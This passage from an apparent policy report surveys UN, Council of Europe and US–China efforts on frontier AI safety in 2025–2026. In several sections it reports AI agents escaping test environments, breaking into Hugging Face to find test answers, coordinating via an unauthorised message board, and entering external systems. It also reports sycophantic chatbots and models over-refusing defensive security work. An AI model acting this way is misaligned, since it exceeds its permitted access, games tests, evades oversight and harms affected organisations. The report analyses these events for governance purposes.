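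On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the resolution is precise about the new institutions but places no obligation on states or developers to make AI safer. Delegation is also low, because the panel can assess evidence but has no authority to inspect a laboratory or rule on anyone's conduct.

Governments disagreed about who should control the panel. CSIS reports that many Western states wanted an independent body chosen on merit, while many developing countries stressed sovereignty and the right of states to shape the panel. The resolution partly met both sides' demands by having the Secretary-General propose the members and the Assembly appoint them. In February 2026 the Assembly approved all 40 proposed members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

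### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue met for its first working session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The organisers had spent six months consulting governments and others, and had received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. They would have little to do under a safety rule for such developers, and its success would depend on the United States and China. But training and computing power would help them directly, and the UN has long experience of organising such aid. Their ranking is better evidence of what they wanted from the UN than of how dangerous they thought AI was.

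The United States did not attend the UN's formal launch of the Dialogue in September 2025, but it later sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva, where she spoke about economic growth and wider use of AI. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, warned against a race to the bottom and asked for a credible scientific baseline.

At a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised two weeks later, several participants called the Geneva meeting a qualified success. Some saw it as the first real opportunity for developing countries to influence global AI governance. Others found the debate abstract and could not see what it would lead to. The Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so the Dialogue may end well before the panel's three-year term.

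### What the panel found

Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. They presented its preliminary report in Geneva. One of the report's main safety findings is that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, the capacity grows between three and eight times in a year, so a yearly report is partly out of date before the next one appears. The panel plans to issue shorter briefs on particular subjects between reports.

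The panel also documented links between severe mental health harms and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. It found that AI development is highly concentrated, with the United States holding about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The other 191 member states share the rest. An agreement that omitted either the United States or China would therefore miss much of the risk.

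Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel described the evidence dilemma governments face in deciding when to act. Bengio helped to lead both reports, and they draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent reports would be.

In September the panel published a brief on AI agents. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the brief's account of how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the July break-in at Hugging Face.

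A shared account of the danger could help even if it isn't binding. If both rival governments believe the panel, they may come closer to the second version of the earlier example, in which each trusts the other enough to accept a safety duty. The United States voted against the panel's members, which is a poor start.

### Neutrality and independence

The panel made no policy recommendations. The resolution had ruled out prescriptions, and the co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's work. Governments that disagree with each other can use the report more easily as a result. However, a health minister without technical staff would learn from it that control methods are inadequate, but not what to require of a supplier.

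Bengio makes recommendations when he speaks for himself. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked the Security Council in September 2026 for licensing of frontier AI. He also wanted international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, which his non-profit laboratory, LawZero, is trying to build. A scientist may reasonably hold such views, but governments that oppose regulation could use them to question the panel's neutrality.

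A week after the panel's report came out, five outside researchers, including Jason Tucker and Virginia Dignum, argued in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence. Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the panel. The rules on nationality, employment and disclosure offer some protection, but they cannot rule out pressure from governments, which choose the members, or from the leading companies, which hold much of the evidence on frontier models. The panel will look more independent if it publishes findings that are unwelcome to both. Its September brief on OpenAI's agents was unwelcome to one company.

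### The Security Council in 2025

The Security Council has 15 members and is responsible for maintaining international peace. Its decisions can bind every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto them. The Council has made binding rules on dangerous technology before. Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliged all states to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

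Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 24 September 2025, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Other speakers, including South Korea's president and Britain's deputy prime minister, wanted formal controls on military AI, according to Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025).

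Kratsios justified the refusal by arguing that heavy regulation stifles innovation, encourages the centralisation of power and makes it more likely that somebody will use AI "for tyranny and conquest", according to *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, a United Nations summary of the debate. He also called "so-called 'existential risks'" an ideological fixation. CSIS also traces the refusal to the AI Action Plan's aims of spreading American technology and countering Chinese influence.

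The argument about centralised power has some merit, since a global regulator could abuse its authority or protect established companies. It applies much less to a duty to report incidents, or to a ban on a few extreme uses that each state enforces at home. Kratsios rejected all of these without distinguishing between them.

China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, took the opposite view. He wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for global AI governance and said the Council was "duty-bound" to help, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). He also attacked artificial barriers to technology, a reference to American export controls. CSIS concludes that China saw the UN as a way to weaken American leadership and gain goodwill among developing countries. The UN suits that purpose because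 most of its members are developing countries.

### France's case in 2026

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting on the 23rd about frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained the decision in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) by pointing to serious incidents that summer at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both promised to secure their models better.

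Over five days in July, OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions inside Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to a test they had been given. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached external systems during similar tests. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reported that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed on the day of the meeting that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June.

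Barrot argued that models which act outside the limits their designers set are a real threat to security. France also told the Council that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, supported the French view. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying that any technology affecting warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council".

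The argument about weapons is the stronger part of France's case, because the Council has already treated the spread of such weapons to private groups as a threat to peace. It is less clear whether the break-ins are also such a threat. They crossed borders and exposed weak controls, but ordinary regulators could handle incidents of that size if they had the power. Both companies are American, and the American government has chosen voluntary oversight.

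The five permanent members took these positions:

| State | Position on 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | States should write common rules within the UN, and capabilities should not grow faster than people can assess and control them |
| Britain | Governments should ensure safety and make companies transparent, under a single set of global standards |
| United States | Allies should share in the benefits of American AI, without a pause or a new global governance structure |
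| China | The UN should be the main channel for a widely agreed framework, with open-source technology and no exclusive groups |
| Russia | Humans should keep control, but each state should decide how, and talks should be between governments and by consensus |

Kratsios said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development, according to *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026). The day before, Trump had called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" in his General Assembly speech (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that even Xi Jinping's position differed from Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". Like the United States, however, Russia wanted controls to remain national.

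China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, according to Xinhua. He did not propose a specific binding limit on Chinese developers. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, although it is outside the UN. As long as Washington refuses to negotiate, China can support global rules without showing how much restraint it would accept itself.

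### What the company heads asked for

Bengio addressed the Council along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. All four wanted a better system for reporting AI incidents. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman also asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.

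Amodei made the most detailed proposal. He wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and technical ways for states to check each other's compliance. He also asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control. Such rules would bind Anthropic's competitors too, which is consistent with the reason the company gave for dropping its promise to pause alone. Bengio thought the companies were overstating the competition between them. He told the Council that the race was "not a law of nature" and that the companies could slow down if they chose.

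Delangue warned that the greatest danger was an imbalance in access to powerful AI, including between attackers and defenders. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American models refused more requests. Safeguards that stop a criminal from writing an exploit can also hinder an engineer who needs to understand one during an attack. A global testing standard would therefore have to measure wrongful refusals as well as dangerous answers.

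The meeting was a briefing, and the Council adopted no decision. Any binding resolution on frontier AI would need the United States to support it or at least abstain.

### The Bridgetown summit

The UN tried a less ambitious approach in Barbados, where Secretary-General António Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley hosted a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Guterres asked states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks. He also wanted independent, credible oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

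His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had explained beforehand that countries would use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A government without such a team may not notice that an AI agent has entered its network. For these countries, capacity-building is partly a safety measure, so the two priorities in the Geneva consultation overlap.

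The organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, and planned no negotiated text. The resulting Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that they also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland and Norway had launched a call with that aim around the General Assembly session in September, and 32 states had signed it by the summit.

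Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade states to meet the deadline. The United States could accept a voluntary framework without giving up its opposition to global governance, as it did with the New Delhi declaration. The independent oversight will be harder to agree on, because someone would have to judge whether governments or companies had managed risks properly.

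### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

Scientists and former politicians had asked for much more a year earlier. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published during the General Assembly session of September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines", meaning things that no AI system may do or be used to do. The signatories wanted these limits in operation by the same deadline, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Such an agreement would rank high on obligation, precision and delegation, unlike anything the UN has adopted on AI.

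More than 200 people signed at first, including ten Nobel Prize winners and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* notes that the companies' chief executives did not sign and that the call did not say where the red lines should be. An earlier statement, which many of the same people had signed, was more specific, proposing bans on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, seek power, carry out cyberattacks by themselves or deliberately underperform in tests. Senior Chinese scientists supported both texts.

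Leaving out the details made it easier to gather signatures but left governments with the hardest work. A ban on cyberattacks by AI agents, for example, would need a definition of an attack that still lets companies test their own defences. Inspectors would then need a way to detect violations inside private data centres.

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the signatories wanted, and they had less than a month left. They did not negotiate one at the Geneva Dialogue, the Security Council meeting or the Bridgetown summit, and the United States still opposed the kind of international control it would require. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons comes closest to a red line that rivals might accept, since the United States and China already belong to the treaty that bans biological weapons. That treaty has no system for verifying compliance,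 so a ban on using AI to make these weapons would need its own.

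## The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member states, has produced a treaty on AI, which the United Nations has not. The treaty, known as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, deals with the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, though all EU countries belong to it. The convention's legal duties on risk assessment, remedies and oversight are not yet in force, and they would probably not change how any frontier developer works.

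### Signatures and ratifications

To enter into force, the treaty needs ratification by five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed the treaty's status as follows.

| Group | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members (15) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
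| Other states (5) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |
| European Union | Yes | 15 May 2026 |

The EU ratified the treaty at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Its ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Four more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least three members. The treaty then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if four states had ratified on 24 October, it could not enter into force before 1 February 2027.

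No EU country has signed separately, because the EU joined as a bloc. The missing ratifications will probably have to come from the 15 Council of Europe members in the table. Only four members outside the EU have not signed: Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

The United States signed the treaty on the first day, under President Biden. Until it ratifies, its only duty under the treaty is not to undermine it. Ratification is possible in principle, as the United States ratified the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention in 2006, five years after signing it. But the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, and the Senate would normally have to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority.

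China took no part in drafting the treaty. Once the treaty is in force, China could join only if every party agreed to invite it. China has meanwhile ratified the agreement founding its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

### The negotiations

According to the Council of Europe's summary of the treaty, one committee began studying in 2019 whether such a treaty was feasible, and a second took over in 2022 to write it. Eleven states from outside the organisation took part as observers, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Observers could argue over the wording, but only member states sit on the Committee of Ministers, which adopted the text on 17 May 2024. The United States still had influence, because a treaty it refused to sign would not cover most of the leading developers.

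According to press reports at the time, one of two American demands was that states draft the treaty in a smaller group without civil society, which they began to do in early 2023. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) counts 68 representatives of civil society and industry as observers on the committee. They could comment on drafts but did not attend the meetings where states settled much of the wording. This fits Natorski's (2025) argument in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that many groups take part in international talks on AI while states keep the decisive say.

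The other demand was that the treaty cover governments' own use of AI and let each state decide whether to include companies. The European Commission wanted companies covered by default. In early 2024, dozens of civil society groups and academics urged the negotiators to treat companies and public bodies alike and to reject a blanket exemption for national security. The EU's data protection supervisor, whose staff belonged to the EU delegation, warned that the treaty's provisions were so general that parties would apply them differently.

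References to safety also disappeared during the talks. A Council of Europe draft from December 2023 contained three versions of a sentence in the preamble. One called for "technical robustness and safety", and another for "safe and transparent" design. The final preamble mentions only "trustworthiness".

### What a party must do

The convention, which is number 225 in the treaty series of the Council of Europe (2024), sets out seven principles, such as transparency, equality and reliability. The more practical duties are in four places:

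- Risk and impact assessment (Article 16). Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after significant changes. A party must also assess whether to ban or suspend uses that it considers incompatible with those values.
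- Remedies (Articles 14 and 15). People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to obtain enough information to contest its decisions and must be able to complain to an authority.
- Oversight (Article 26). Each party must have at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance.
- The Conference of the Parties (Articles 23 and 24). Representatives of the parties meet to discuss problems, exchange information and recommend how to interpret the treaty. Each party reports to them within two years of joining and periodically after that.

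Under the treaty, a city that uses an AI system to decide who receives housing benefit would have to document how it uses the system. A tenant whose claim it refused would need access to enough of that information to challenge the refusal, and an authority to complain to. Many European countries already give people similar rights under administrative and data protection law. The treaty lets a party "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country with adequate laws need not pass new ones. The explanatory report states that the drafters did not intend to create new human rights.

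### The choice over private companies

The treaty's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, which includes most AI development, Article 3 requires a party to "address risks and impacts" but lets it choose how. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.

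Norway and the EU have chosen to apply the obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures. The remaining signatories had not declared a choice by October 2026 and can wait until they ratify.

According to the explanatory report, "other appropriate measures" may be voluntary. A state could therefore meet a binding duty through voluntary commitments. If the United States ratified the treaty on these terms, it might present the safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 as its way of addressing the risks.

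That reading is open to challenge. The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation, and the scholarly article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* points out that the Vienna Convention requires the treaty's words to be read in their ordinary meaning. A measure that does not reduce a risk is hard to call "appropriate". But a government can keep to the weaker reading, because the treaty gives no court the power to overrule it.

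Federal states can also reserve the right to take on the treaty's obligations only as far as their constitutional division of powers allows, provided that the central government itself is bound. If the United States made this reservation, its federal government would have to recommend the treaty's provisions to states such as California or Texas on matters within their powers, but could not be held responsible if they did nothing. The treaty permits no other reservation.

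### National security, defence and research

A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a public body or a company carries them out. Such activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes it.

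The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity. An intelligence agency that uses a frontier model to find weaknesses in foreign networks can be exempt, while a hospital using the same model is not. The treaty also covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. Each party decides which activities qualify for the exemption, and civil society groups feared that governments would apply it broadly, especially to surveillance.

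The treaty's national security exemption matters for frontier safety because governments, including the American and British ones, increasingly treat the most serious AI risks as security matters. A government could argue that the exemption covers its tests of whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The treaty would then not require it to report on those tests to the other parties.

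The treaty also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A test that can expose personal data in another company's systems would probably fall within the treaty, but a test confined to the laboratory would not, even if the model were dangerous.

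### No court and no penalties

If two parties disagree about what the treaty requires, Article 29 requires them to negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice. The Conference of the Parties can help settle the dispute and make recommendations, but it cannot give a state orders or fine it. Its members are the governments it would review, and they have reason to be gentle with each other because each will have to present its own report.

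A person harmed by an AI system cannot complain to the Conference. People in the member states can take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights, which is also part of the Council of Europe, but the court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, not the AI treaty. It has no authority over Canada, Japan or the United States.

Much therefore depends on the national oversight bodies. Article 26 requires them to be independent and properly equipped, which goes further than any of the summit declarations. A party can give the task to an existing regulator, such as its data protection authority, which may know little about frontier models.

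On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the treaty ranks above the 2018 European declaration, but by less than its legal status suggests.

| Scale | 2018 declaration | Framework Convention, once in force |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Very low: states agree mostly to talk or make an effort | High in form ("shall"), but weakened by phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "as appropriate" |
| Precision | Low: nobody could show that a state had failed to "encourage" something | Low to moderate: clear on reports and oversight bodies, vague on which risks to reduce and how far |
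| Delegation | None | Low: national bodies oversee compliance, but the parties review each other and no court decides |

The convention's clearest gain is procedural. Unlike the 2018 signatories, its parties have a deadline for their first report and a body to send it to, so a missing report would at least be easy to notice. Leaving the convention also takes longer than revoking an executive order, because a party that withdraws remains bound for at least three months.

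### What it means for frontier models

According to the explanatory report, the drafters drew on the Bletchley Declaration and the G7's Hiroshima code, but the treaty does not mention frontier models, biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It sets no threshold of computing power or capability. It does not contain the word "safety", although Article 13, on supervised testing environments, is titled "Safe innovation".

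Severe risks may still be covered indirectly. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon threatens the right to life, and Article 16 requires parties to consider the severity and probability of effects on human rights. On that argument, a party ought to have some measure in place for such a model, and testing before release would be an obvious one. The weakness is the phrase "where appropriate", which lets a party decide that a developer's own tests are enough.

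Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, note that most international law addresses governments. A developer would thus feel the treaty only through what its own government, or that of a country where it sells, did to comply:

- In the EU, the AI Act already requires more of frontier developers than the treaty does, so ratification changes nothing for Mistral AI or for American companies selling there.
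- OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are based in the United States, which has not ratified and could rely on voluntary measures if it did.
- Chinese developers are outside the treaty, except where they sell in a country that applies it to companies.
- Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, and Cohere is Canadian. Both countries have signed and neither has a general AI statute, so ratification could lead to new duties there. Either government could also point to existing laws and voluntary testing.

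The treaty alone would therefore not require any developer to act differently. Its main effect on frontier safety may be to make it harder for parties to abandon the rules they already have. If the EU repealed the AI Act after the treaty took effect, the treaty would still require it to take some measures on AI risk, though it could largely choose which ones. The EU could also still postpone particular duties, as it did in 2026.

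### The case for adding protocols later

Defenders of the treaty can reply that a framework convention is meant to be general. The preamble allows for "further instruments to address specific issues", and the Conference of the Parties is to consider additions and amendments. The drafters also expected that countries which do not yet apply the obligations to companies would change their approach as their regulation developed. On this view, the flexible first text brought in states such as Japan and the United States, and they can negotiate stricter rules once they are used to working together.

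The ozone treaties are the best precedent for adding precise limits to a vague convention, because the Montreal Protocol did so after only two years. The United States, home to some of the largest producers of the restricted chemicals, supported those limits but opposes comparable ones on AI.

The Council of Europe's record suggests that its treaties adapt more slowly than AI advances. Its data protection convention dates from 1981, and a protocol requiring independent supervisory authorities followed in 2001. States agreed on a broader modernisation in 2018, but it still lacked the necessary ratifications more than six years later. The UN panel estimates that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles within months.

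An amendment to the AI treaty takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a single government could block a rule on frontier models. A separate protocol would avoid this because it would bind only the states that ratified it. Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU could use one to agree on common pre-release tests and apply them to any American or Chinese model sold in their markets. They would not need US approval, but a developer might withhold its best models from them.

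## The US–China incident channel and the Paris Declaration on AI safety

In the summer of 2026, AI agents got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. In response, the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. That month, a group of leaders from other countries called for mandatory testing and an international institution. In November, nine governments, not including the United States or China, signed a declaration in Paris with nine companies. The United States and China promised each other very little, although they have authority over most frontier developers. The other governments promised more, but their commitments mostly concern models built in other countries.

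### Earlier talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese experts had already discussed AI and national security unofficially for seven years. Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing ran the talks. They let former officials and scholars try out ideas that their governments could disown. David Edelman, an American participant, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the talks rested on mutual interest, because the two governments did not trust each other. Both worried that terrorists or criminals might use AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks.

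The Biden administration held one official meeting on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Ryan Hass, who also takes part in the unofficial talks, called the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides had not agreed on an agenda or goals. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once treated climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

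The United States and China found it easier to agree on a narrower subject. When President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US national security commission had recommended seeking such a promise from China three years earlier. The understanding has no means of verification and does not define human control. For example, it leaves open whether an officer is in control if they have two minutes to approve a launch that a computer recommends. It also required little of either government, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine decide.

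Official talks on AI then lapsed. In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume them, according to a Chinese foreign ministry announcement reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. Expectations for the first round were low. Consultant Paul Triolo thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what a frontier model is, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

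Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The talks left out American export controls on chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Leaving them out made agreement easier, but they are the main way the United States tries to slow Chinese AI development.

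### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The American wording below comes from the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

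| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "Exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

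The two governments' accounts use different names for the technology but are otherwise so similar that officials must have negotiated the wording. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. China kept "AI" in its own text. Its foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The disagreement is harmless in itself, but the two governments gave different accounts of a simple point of vocabulary, and they have not yet publicly agreed on what "incident" means.

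AI was the seventh of eight items on the Chinese list. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if a faulty AI system did something that looked like a military attack.

### What counts as an incident

Neither government has published a definition. The American fact sheet does not give one (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

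Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union defined that link in far more detail. Their 1963 memorandum specified teleprinters at both ends and a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war.

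An AI channel might help if, for example, an American company's agent escaped from a test and entered the control system of a Chinese electricity company. This would look to the engineers in China much like an attack by the American government. A quick warning from Washington, with technical details, could help them shut the agent out and give Beijing a reason not to retaliate.

The American government would first have to know about the escape, and no general federal law requires developers to report one. California requires a report but usually allows 15 days. Chinese officials would then have to answer the call, and in February 2023 China declined one from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. They would also have to believe the warning, which could be difficult because a government that had ordered a real attack might also call it an accident.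 A useful warning would also reveal something about the sender's models and how their safeguards had failed, so each government would be tempted to say as little as possible.

If the definition covers only threats to national security, as the United States proposed in September, neither side would have to report a smaller break-in that might be an early sign of something worse. A wide definition would cover such cases, but it would also require each government to tell its main rival about many embarrassing failures. The two governments might start with a narrow category that both fear, such as an AI agent that has entered the other country's power grid or water supply.

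### From Washington to Shenzhen

Bessent described a broader agenda on 10 November, a week before travelling to China with Trump. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". China does not belong to the network of testing institutes that grew out of the AI summits, so even a modest exchange of testing methods would be new. Trump had been less enthusiastic in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

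Meanwhile, on 16 November, the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Three days later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

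Back in Washington, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement from the same interview. In one, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" may start without a human. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second. Both versions go further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Bessent didn't mention any way to check compliance. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

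Analysts disagree about how useful these steps are. In ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Company leaders feel the same competitive pressure. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improved relations.

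Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, was more hopeful. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), he saw the emphasis on regular contact between officials and armed forces as an attempt to make stability outlast the leaders' personal goodwill. Kreps and Wang could both be right, because a working channel could make an AI accident less likely to lead to a conflict without reducing the number of accidents.

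The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Stan reports that President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, insisted the talks must not "drift toward global governance". Xinhua reported in September that China's foreign ministry wants to continue the talks while building a global system centred on the United Nations. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

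### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September, three days before Trump received Xi at the White House, a group of other leaders published a much more ambitious text. Finland and Norway had started it. The signatories of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, pointed to AI systems that had recently got around test safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. They made three requests:

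1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

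The signatories call on companies to make testing mandatory, but a company can only set that requirement for itself. Requiring every developer to test takes a law. The EU has passed one for the most capable models, while most of the other signatories have no comparable rule and did not promise to introduce one.

The proposed institution would address the main weakness of nearly every AI agreement so far, which is that nobody can check compliance. It could raise the chance *p* of detecting a violation, but only if the United States and China let its inspectors into laboratories or data centres. The signatories agreed only to "explore" the idea, a commitment they could meet by holding a few meetings.

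Edelman recalled that someone at a UN conference in Geneva that summer had asked for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He thought the idea was powerful and clear but doubted it would transfer easily, because international organisations may react even more slowly than governments, and because AI comes mainly from private companies, so no state has a monopoly to place under inspection. Private development makes inspection harder but does not rule it out, since training a frontier model still takes large data centres, which a government can find.

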